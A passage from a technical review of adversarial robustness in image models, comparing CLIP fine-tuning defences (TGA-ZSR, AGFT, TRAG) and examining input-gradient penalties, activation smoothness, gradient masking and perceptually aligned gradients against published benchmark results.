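Waseda and colleagues found the opposite. Their TGA-ZSR network scored 15.81% under ten steps of PGD but 0.16% under Carlini-Wagner, where the other methods scored between 23% and 26%. This looks like severe gradient masking, but the comparison has problems. Waseda and colleagues kept the settings Yu and colleagues had chosen for Tiny-ImageNet. If those included the original training budget of 1/255, the test attacks were four times as large as any the network had trained on. Waseda and colleagues also report different clean accuracies for TGA-ZSR in different tables, which suggests that they tested more than one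 network.

TGA-ZSR was strongest on ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. In the AGFT retest at 1/255, it scored 51.56% there under AutoAttack, compared with 32.83% for PMG-AFT. On the other 14 datasets, TGA-ZSR averaged 39.1% and PMG-AFT 40.6%. If TGA-ZSR preserved CLIP's general knowledge, its advantage should appear on those other datasets.

In the TRAG paper, Cui and colleagues measured how far each tuned model's image vectors had moved from the original CLIP's, with all vectors scaled to length 1. On clean images from datasets outside the training set, the average squared distance was 0.663 for TGA-ZSR, 0.444 for TeCoA and 0.161 for FARE. TGA-ZSR's vectors had moved furthest of all the methods tested, even though one of its penalties is meant to prevent this. Evidently, keeping the attention map for one caption stable does not stop the image vector from changing.

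### Guidance without heatmaps

The newer methods tie the model to CLIP's vectors or predictions instead of its heatmaps. QT-AFT keeps the vector of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's vector for the clean image, as FARE does, and adds a loss on image captions. A second model writes a caption of about 50 words for each training image, and the training attack tries to push the image away from the whole caption. Waseda and colleagues argue that attacks that only push an image away from its class name teach the model to protect only what distinguishes the training classes. Replacing the captions with class names lowered average robust accuracy at 4/255 from 25.8% to 23.3%.

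AGFT uses the original CLIP's prediction for the clean image as the training target for the attacked one. The target for class $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $\gamma$, set to 0.4, makes the target less confident. The chosen temperature is 1/180, so in the earlier example "dog" would be about four times as likely as "wolf" instead of seven. The target still records that the dog looks somewhat like a wolf, which a plain label discards. AGFT needs no map, so it also works on CLIP models built from convolutional networks, which TGA-ZSR does not support.

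TRAG limits how far the image vector moves, more strictly in some directions than in others. If $\Delta r$ is the change in the vector, the similarity to a caption with vector $s$ changes by $s\cdot\Delta r$, so movement at right angles to $s$ doesn't affect it. TRAG makes small changes to the word embeddings of 1,000 class names and records which way the caption vectors move. It then penalises $\Delta r$ most in those directions, with more weight on the class names that fit the image.

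This refinement contributes only a small part of TRAG's robustness. With the same training procedure at 2/255, TRAG reached 35.09% robust accuracy, compared with 34.91% for matching CLIP's predictions and 34.44% for penalising all directions equally. TRAG improved more over prediction matching on clean images, where its accuracy was 59.60% compared with 54.81%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) describes another method without heatmaps, which gives more weight to attacked images on which the model is unsure. Naghavian and Tavassolipour trained on Tiny-ImageNet, as Yu and colleagues did. They report that their method beats PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, but under PGD-100 and Carlini-Wagner they claim an improvement only over PMG-AFT. This fits the original results, where TGA-ZSR looked much stronger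 under those two attacks than under AutoAttack.

Some defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and correct the image or its vector at test time. In Fu and Zhang's comparison under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, one such method, COLA, scored 77.2% on pet photographs, compared with 41.2% for PMG-AFT. But Cui and colleagues point out in the AGFT paper that test-time defences assume the attacker has no access to the defence. Early purifiers looked successful because they were tested under the same weak assumption.

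Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes by orders of magnitude. They believe this is the main source of the fine-tuned model's robustness, an explanation that does not involve attention. FARE keeps more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA or PMG-AFT and is less robust than either in their tests. They also argue that the lower sensitivity makes the encoder less expressive.

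## Can a penalty on input gradients replace adversarial training?

If fine-tuned CLIP is robust because it is less sensitive to small pixel changes, as Xing and colleagues believe, a defender can train for low sensitivity directly by penalising the size of the input gradient. This requires no attacked images, because the penalty uses only the gradient at the clean image. For years the method produced less robust networks than adversarial training. In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet, with 63% of the computation, using a network with smooth activation functions. The penalty still falls behind when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the image.

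### From adversarial training to a penalty

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within the budget. The calculation behind PGD's sign step gives a first-order estimate of that loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

Training a network to minimise the right side is a first-order approximation of adversarial training. Computing the right side takes one gradient at the clean image, whereas finding the left side takes a search with several PGD steps.

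*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the right norm for the penalty depends on the attack. If the attack budget caps the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty should use the Euclidean length of the gradient. The paper also proves a link to an early form of adversarial training that gives equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version. To first order, the average of those two losses is $L + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_1$.

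Their theory also explains why ordinary networks have such large gradients. A neuron with $d$ inputs usually starts with weights of about $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps signals at a stable size from layer to layer. But $d$ gradient entries of that size add up to about $\sqrt d$. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same per-pixel budget should do about seven times as much damage to an untrained network. In their experiments, this dependence on image size persisted after training but faded as they penalised the gradient more strongly.

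### What the approximation leaves out

The next term in the expansion is the curvature:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Suppose that changing one pixel by $\delta$ gives a loss of $0.1 + 20{,}000\,\delta^2$. The gradient at the clean image is zero, and so is the penalty. But a change of 0.01 raises the loss to 2.1, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to 12%.

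Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a condition for robustness. They use a loss $\ell$ equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, so the network is right whenever $\ell$ is negative. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the first-order approximation. No attack within the budget can succeed if

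$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon) < 0 .$$

Satisfying this condition requires a small gradient, a clear lead for the correct class, and a loss that does not curve upwards much nearby. Dividing every class score by 10 would make the gradient ten times smaller, but the lead would shrink by the same factor and the same attacks would succeed. Finlay and Oberman point out that one form of gradient masking works this way. They could only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so for real networks the condition indicates robustness but does not guarantee it.

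The approximation may also hold over a much shorter distance than the attacks in this field cover. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) changed images by increasing amounts and compared the responses of seven image encoders with the linear prediction from their derivatives. Along random directions, the typical response fell outside a 10% tolerance of the prediction before the change reached a third of a grey level (1/255). An attack with a budget of 4/255 can move every value by four grey levels. Adversarial training greatly reduced the predicted response of ResNet-50s, but the prediction did not hold over a longer distance, with a typical limit of 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels.

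Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the encoders' output vectors rather than the loss along a PGD attack, so their limits do not carry over exactly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared predicted and measured damage from attacks and concluded that the first-order term dominates in practice. The derivation is a reason to try the penalty, but only attacks on the trained network can show whether it works.

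### Double backpropagation and a shortcut

Training with the penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. Each step works as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient, and the software adds up its absolute values.
3. A second backward pass goes through both earlier passes to find how each weight affects that sum.

Training with a penalty on input gradients uses double backpropagation. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass to the backward pass. The software does not need to build the full matrix of second derivatives. For a network with $n$ layers, Etmann counts $4n-1$ large operations per training step, compared with $2n-1$ for ordinary training.

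Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1991 to help networks generalise to new data. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples in 2017, and other groups tried different norms and derivatives, with mixed results. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman wrote that the method had "so far not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training". Researchers also distrusted it because several other defences based on small gradients had turned out to mask gradients.

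Finlay and Oberman replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference, which estimates the slope from the loss at two nearby points:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is a small step. For a per-pixel budget, $d$ is instead the sign of the gradient, also scaled to length 1. The formula then estimates $\|\nabla_x L\|_1^2$ up to a constant factor. One backward pass finds $d$. The method holds $d$ fixed, so a second, ordinary backward pass is enough to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, the method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

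They expected training to reduce the curvature as a side benefit, because the error of the finite difference depends on it. But they set $h$ to 0.01, which is less than 1% of the Euclidean length of a full 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, so the formula measures curvature only very close to the image.

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

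| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and put adversarial training ahead by about 5%. Against attacks of size 8/255, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 leads by roughly that much. The network adversarially trained at 8/255, which is the proper comparison, leads by 12.7 points. The penalised network had seven points higher clean accuracy than that network and took less than half as long to train.

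On ImageNet, the best ResNet-50 trained with a gradient penalty had the correct class in its top five predictions for 47.21% of images at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 4.07% at 8/255. There was no adversarially trained baseline for comparison because training one would have taken too much compute. These networks all used ReLU, the most common activation function, which later proved poorly suited to exact gradient penalties.

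### The 2024 ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to double backpropagation and the unsquared norm. Their loss is

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,\qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},\quad \sigma = 0.225 .$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ converts the budget to the network's input scale, because the software divides pixel values by roughly $\sigma$ before the network receives them. Relative to the classification loss, the gradient term has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order formula gives for a budget of 4/255, so the network in effect trains for a budget of 6/255.

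They took a Swin-B (a vision transformer) that had already been trained on clean images and trained it for another 100 epochs. The adversarially trained network started from the same kind of checkpoint and used three PGD steps per batch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
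| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better clean accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering that of the classification loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy slightly, to 52.48%, but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

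The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a small ResNet-18. The penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. Both robust figures are far below the leaderboard's best of over 70%, so this is a comparison between two modest networks. The paper also lists the baseline's perturbation budget in training as 4/255, half that of the test, which put the baseline at a disadvantage if it is not a misprint.

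First-order theory implies that the penalty should behave much like training on FGSM images, but in practice FGSM training was much less stable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on FGSM images, and its accuracy under PGD collapsed after 43 epochs. At epoch 57 it still classified 52% of FGSM images correctly, but only 9.78% of PGD-100 images. A network can do well in FGSM training by curving the loss so that it stays low after one large step. The penalty measures the slope of the loss at the clean image, and training with it did not collapse.

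Training with the gradient penalty was still delicate. The gradient changes size sharply in the first epochs, and even smooth networks failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest this may be another reason earlier attempts disappointed.

### Why ReLU gets in the way

To isolate the role of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU. They fine-tuned every version, including the one with ReLU, for three epochs, then trained each for 50 epochs with the penalty or with adversarial training.

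| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network could not learn the task at this penalty strength.

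A single hidden unit shows what goes wrong. Let the output be $f(x) = \phi(wx+b)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. The input gradient and its derivative with respect to the bias $b$ are

$$\frac{df}{dx} = w\,\phi'(wx+b), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\frac{df}{dx} = w\,\phi''(wx+b).$$

ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, has a slope of 1 above zero and 0 below. With $w = 2$, $x = 1$ and $b = -1.9$, the unit has $z = wx + b = 0.1$, so its input gradient is 2. Lowering $b$ by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the input gradient to 0. But $\phi''$ is zero on both sides of $z = 0$, so the penalty's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero and gradient descent on the penalty does not lower $b$.

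GELU has almost the same shape as ReLU but bends gradually around zero. The input gradient starts at 1.16 and falls to 0.84 when $b$ falls by 0.2. The derivative of the input gradient with respect to $b$ is about 1.6 at the start, so gradient descent lowers $b$.

In a deep ReLU network, the gradient of a class score is a product of weight matrices and on-off gates. Double backpropagation differentiates that product with respect to the weights but treats the gates as constants. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for penalties on a ReLU readout, where the biases get no training signal from the penalty. If the penalty is on the gradient of the loss instead of a score, the biases get a signal through the predicted probabilities, but still none through the gates. Much of the penalty's remaining effect is to shrink the weights, which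 also weakens the class scores. That may be why the ReLU network's clean accuracy fell to 16.94%.

Etmann argued in 2019 that the jumps in the penalty should matter little, because training smooths them out by averaging the penalty over a batch of images. The evidence was a toy network with 13 hidden units that learned a sine curve. Averaging does make each jump smaller, but an average of step functions is still flat between jumps, so it does not restore the missing signal.

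The best evidence that the second derivative is responsible comes from a related penalty. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) penalised the gradient with respect to the *weights* to improve accuracy on clean images. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% on ImageNet. Increasing the penalty improved the GELU network's accuracy up to a point but steadily reduced the ReLU network's.

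They then changed only how the software computes second derivatives, leaving each function's forward pass and first derivative the same. They gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, a narrow bump around zero, and set GELU's to zero. This made the penalty work better with ReLU and worse with GELU. No one has yet run this test for input gradients, but the mathematical cause is the same.

At least one version of the method works with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman used it in their networks and gained real robustness on CIFAR-10. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, and some ReLUs may be active at one point but not the other, which could supply part of the missing signal. They also worked with smaller images.

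More smoothness is not always better either. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends in adversarially trained CIFAR networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The best functions therefore bent much more sharply than GELU, whose largest second derivative is about 0.8. The experiments did not include gradient penalties, which may have a different optimum.

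### What the gradient sizes predict

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured gradients in publicly available networks, using 10,000 ImageNet images. The average of $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ was 3,892 for a standard Swin-B and 37.42 for an adversarially trained one. The paper does not give the input scale for these figures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first-order rise in the loss at 4/255 is

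$$\tfrac{4}{255}\times 3892 \approx 61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{4}{255}\times 37.42 \approx 0.59 .$$

If the gradients refer to the network's normalised inputs, both numbers are 4.4 times larger. The ratio between them is about 100 either way.

On the first scale, a rise of 0.59 would lower the probability of the correct class from 90% to 50%, a serious but tolerable drop. A rise of 61 is unrealistic, because guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. The straight-line approximation must therefore fail long before the attack reaches its limit. Still, such a large predicted rise means that an attacker needs only a tiny part of the allowed perturbation to fool the standard network.

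The robust network's gradients also vary in size between images, averaging 10.96 for images it still classified correctly under PGD-10 and 75.90 for the rest. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second group includes images the network misclassified before any attack, and the loss tends to have a large gradient on such images anyway. The two averages combine to 37.42 only if those images are included.

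### Is the robustness real?

A penalty on the gradient of the cross-entropy deserves particular suspicion, because PGD usually follows exactly that gradient. Training might simply have made it useless to the attacker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several tests that should have exposed this:

- AutoAttack, which does not depend on the cross-entropy gradient alone, targeted the whole network. There was no cleaning step or random component to get around.
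- Adding further attacks to AutoAttack fooled only another 0.08% of images, and doubling the number of steps fooled another 0.02%.
- Accuracy under PGD-100 was 54%, close to the 51.58% under AutoAttack.
- Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks, leaving 63.59% accuracy. Gradient masking often produces the opposite pattern.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

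The last test is useful because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the image entirely, so any remaining accuracy reflects a failure of the attack. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could set every pixel to any value, a clear case of gradient masking.

These checks make the result more credible than most in this field. But no independent group appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment, and the accuracy figures are not backed by repeated training runs.

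### Where adversarial training stays ahead

The advantage of adversarial training grows with the perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack, it was 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Under PGD-100, it kept growing at larger budgets but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

The small differences at 1/255 and 2/255 probably overstate how well the penalty compares with adversarial training. The adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, and a smaller budget usually works better against smaller attacks. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results, the network trained at 2/255 beat the one trained at 8/255 by six points when the attack was also limited to 2/255.

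Curvature helps explain why the advantage grows. At clean images, the average Euclidean length of the gradient was 0.31 for both Swin networks, and the average curvature in the sharpest direction was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. For the ordinary network, the curvature was about a million. The penalty therefore flattened the loss around clean images without measuring curvature directly.

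As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from the clean image towards an attacked version, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the network trained with the penalty than in the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked image, while the penalty controls only the slope at the clean image. The researchers suggest that the penalty may overfit to clean images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen a related problem, with gradients much larger on test images than on training images.

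Gradient and curvature statistics therefore cannot replace an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two adversarially trained networks of different strength. During a 20-step PGD attack, their average losses followed nearly the same smooth curve and ended 0.052 apart.

One way to close the gap is to apply the penalty to attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for one epoch after adversarial training and reached 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% for adversarial training alone. But that brings back the search for attacks, along with its cost. Adding random noise to the images instead, which costs almost nothing, raised the penalty's score only from 51.66% to 52.04%. (The same paper also tries to align gradients with the edges in an image instead of shrinking them.)

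A newer method avoids input gradients but has a similar limit. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes the few directions in which a network is most sensitive and penalises its response to them. For inputs with 784 values, the size of a 28 × 28 picture, seven directions accounted for about two-thirds of the adversarial effect. Training used as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, slightly less than adversarial training with three steps. The reasoning behind the method holds only for small changes, and adversarial training with many steps was substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

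## Do image-like or stable attributions make predictions robust?

An ordinary network's input gradient looks like random noise, but after training with a penalty on that gradient, it looks like a faint sketch of the picture. Adversarial training has the same effect. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and several groups have tried the reverse, training networks to have image-like gradients in the hope of making them robust. Others have trained networks to produce attributions that barely change when the image changes slightly.

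Image-like and stable attributions both make predictions robust to a degree. Aligning gradients with the edges in a picture gave an ImageNet network 35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for ordinary training and 56% for adversarial training. Stable attributions guarantee stable predictions under one strict definition of stability, but under the more common definitions a network can have very stable attributions and no robustness.

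### Why robust networks have image-like gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described the pattern in 2018, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It also appears in networks that are not trained as classifiers. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) shows CIFAR-10 examples in which a network trained to produce robust image representations has less noisy, more image-like gradients.

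Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the pattern with a linear classifier. It computes the score $\langle x, z\rangle$, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient is the weight vector $z$. The smallest change that flips the prediction, measured by Euclidean length, is

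$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta| ,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment. For this classifier, alignment and robustness are the same number.

For a two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$, if the weights are also $(3, 4)$, the gradient points in the same direction as the image and the boundary is 5 away. If the weights are $(1, 0)$, the boundary is 3 away. Multiplying all the weights by 100 makes the gradient 100 times larger but leaves both distances unchanged.

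This definition of robustness ignores the correct label, so a classifier can be robust and still wrong. The argument also depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. If the budget caps the change to each pixel, the distance is $|\langle x, z\rangle| / \|z\|_1$. The image-like weights $(3, 4)$ then give a distance of about 3.6, while the weights $(0, 1)$, which ignore the first pixel, give 4. So under the per-pixel budgets that most of this field uses, the most robust linear classifier for an image need not have an image-like gradient.

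### From linear models to networks

A network with ReLU activations is linear in small regions, so a similar formula holds there. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead. Etmann and colleagues show that

$$m(x) = \langle x, g\rangle + \beta ,$$

where $\beta$ collects the contributions of the network's bias terms. If the network stayed linear all the way to the boundary, the distance to it would be $m(x)/\|g\|$. That gives

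$$\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|} \ \le\ \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|} .$$

The first term on the right is the alignment. When the bias term is small, a network can be robust only if its alignment is high. High alignment does not guarantee robustness, however, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For example, if $\langle x, g\rangle = 10$, $\beta = -9.9$ and $\|g\| = 2$, the alignment is 5, but the lead is only 0.1 and the boundary is 0.05 away.

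A network without biases has $\beta = 0$, and alignment again equals the estimated distance. In that case, though, alignment is hard to separate from gradient size. The lead equals $\|x\|\,\|g\|\cos\delta$, so

$$\|g\| = \frac{m(x)}{\|x\|\cos\delta} .$$

If an image has length 50 and the network has a lead of 10 on it, a cosine of 0.01 between the image and the gradient means that the gradient has length 20 and the boundary is 0.5 away. With a cosine of 0.1, the gradient has length 2 and the boundary is 5 away. For a given image and lead, making the gradient ten times better aligned with the image is the same as making it ten times smaller.

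Etmann and colleagues tested the connection in real networks by training with input-gradient penalties of different strengths. They fine-tuned seven versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distance to the boundary. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with distance at first and then levelled off.

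Across individual images within a single network, distance and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. An image-like gradient for an ImageNet photograph therefore did not indicate that the network was robust on that photograph.

Etmann and colleagues explain how the ImageNet medians could still rise. The product of the image and the normalised gradient had a median near zero, so the gradient pointed along the image about as often as against it. Alignment uses the absolute value of that product, so its median rises when the products spread further from zero in both directions. They also suspect that the penalty makes networks more linear. On ImageNet, the alignment term's share of the right-hand side of the inequality rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust.

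These experiments changed the size of the gradient and observed its alignment, so they cannot show what happens when training changes the alignment directly. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty for that purpose:

$$\|x\|^2\|\nabla S\|^2 - \langle x, \nabla S\rangle^2 ,$$

where $S$ is a class score. It is zero when the gradient points exactly along the image. But a network can also lower it by shrinking the gradient without turning it, because the expression equals $\|x\|^2\|\nabla S\|^2\sin^2\delta$. Halving the gradient cuts the penalty by three-quarters at any angle. Etmann and colleagues warn that any robustness gained this way might come from the smaller gradient.

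### Training gradients to look like pictures

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, tried a different method, called JARN. Like the denoiser CAFD, it trains against a discriminator, which here learns to tell real images from the classifier's own gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the image, then compute the classification loss and its input gradient $J(x)$.
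2. Pass the gradient through a small adaptor $a$, which converts its values to the range of an ordinary image.
3. Show the discriminator $D$ the image and the converted gradient.
4. Update the classifier and the adaptor to fool the discriminator, while the classifier also keeps its classification loss low. At intervals, update the discriminator to separate the two better.

The discriminator tries to raise the following quantity, and the classifier and the adaptor try to lower it:

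$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(a(J(x)))\big)\big].$$

JARN doesn't need adversarial images for training. Chan and colleagues found that using it for only the last quarter of training made the model about as robust as using it throughout.

In their theory, this loss is lowest when the generated picture equals the input image, and they then use the inequality from Etmann and colleagues. Both steps leave a gap. The discriminator receives one picture at a time, so a gradient that looks like a different training image could also fool it. High alignment raises the upper limit on robustness without guaranteeing any, as the example with the large bias term shows. The adaptor can also rescale the gradient, so JARN does not directly limit the gradient's size.

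The table shows accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 76.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With random noise | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0% | 0.02% |
| JARN | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

These scores may overstate JARN's robustness. JARN lost less than one point to an attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, and increasing the attack from five steps to 40 made no difference. Boopathy and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier scored 89.0% at the same budget. Gradient masking is a possible explanation, because JARN reshapes the gradient that PGD follows, and the MNIST tests included no attack that works without that gradient.

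High robustness on MNIST is possible, however, because almost all the pixels are black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move a black or white pixel past mid-grey. A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would remove the whole attack. JARN may have learned something similar, but this would not help with photographs.

Chan and colleagues also report that JARN beat ordinary training under four attacks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Random noise alone also improved robustness there. Adding JARN to adversarial training improved robustness further.

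*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a fixed saliency map for each image to imitate adversarial training. It does so because, late in training, adversarial changes tend to fall on the pixels that distinguish one class from another, which saliency maps also highlight. Finer maps gave larger improvements. However, a fixed map cannot adapt to changes in the network's weaknesses as freshly generated attacks can.

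In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained class gradients to match images that represent each class, taken from real pictures or generative models. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but helped only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Aligning gradients with edges

The best evidence for alignment comes from full-size ImageNet images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first measured how well a network's gradients match the edges in an image. Their edge map $e(x)$ adds the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel, so it is high along outlines and near zero in flat areas. Gradients were largest in the flat areas for ordinary networks and along the edges for robust networks.

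They then trained a Swin transformer to have this property. At each step, the method picks a class $t$ at random, favouring classes to which the network assigns higher probability, and rewards a high cosine similarity between $\nabla_x S_t$ and $e(x)$. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss does not directly penalise large gradients. The last two columns give the correlation with the edge map over 10,000 images, using the logarithms of the absolute values.

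| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Class gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

(The paper also gives 56.12% for the adversarially trained network.)

Edge alignment reached 62% of adversarial training's robust accuracy without training on attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is much stronger evidence than JARN's MNIST scores because it was measured with AutoAttack, which does not rely on a single gradient.

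But robustness did not consistently increase with alignment. Of the three defended networks, the edge-trained one had the best-aligned class gradients and the lowest robust accuracy. The other two had the same alignment to two decimal places, but their robust accuracy differed by more than four points.

Two other versions of the method failed. The first tried to align the gradient of the loss with the edges, but their similarity was still 0.00 after 27 epochs. The second aligned the saliency map, which is the absolute value of the class gradient. It trained successfully and the map matched the edges, but the class gradient changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network did not become robust. A heatmap can therefore look like the image without any gain in robustness.

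### Alignment or a smaller gradient?

One possible explanation for both the success and the failure is that edge alignment shrinks the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which is the quantity an attacker has to change. The successful version pushes the gradients of all the likely classes towards the same edge map, which has no negative values. Gradients that point the same way partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

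If the gradient for "dog" at four pixels along an edge is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the gradient for "wolf" is $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, the two differ by 0.1 at each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01 can then shift the lead of "dog" over "wolf" by at most 0.004. If the gradients are instead $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$, their absolute values still match the edge perfectly, but they differ by 2 at each pixel, and the same attack can shift the lead by 0.08.

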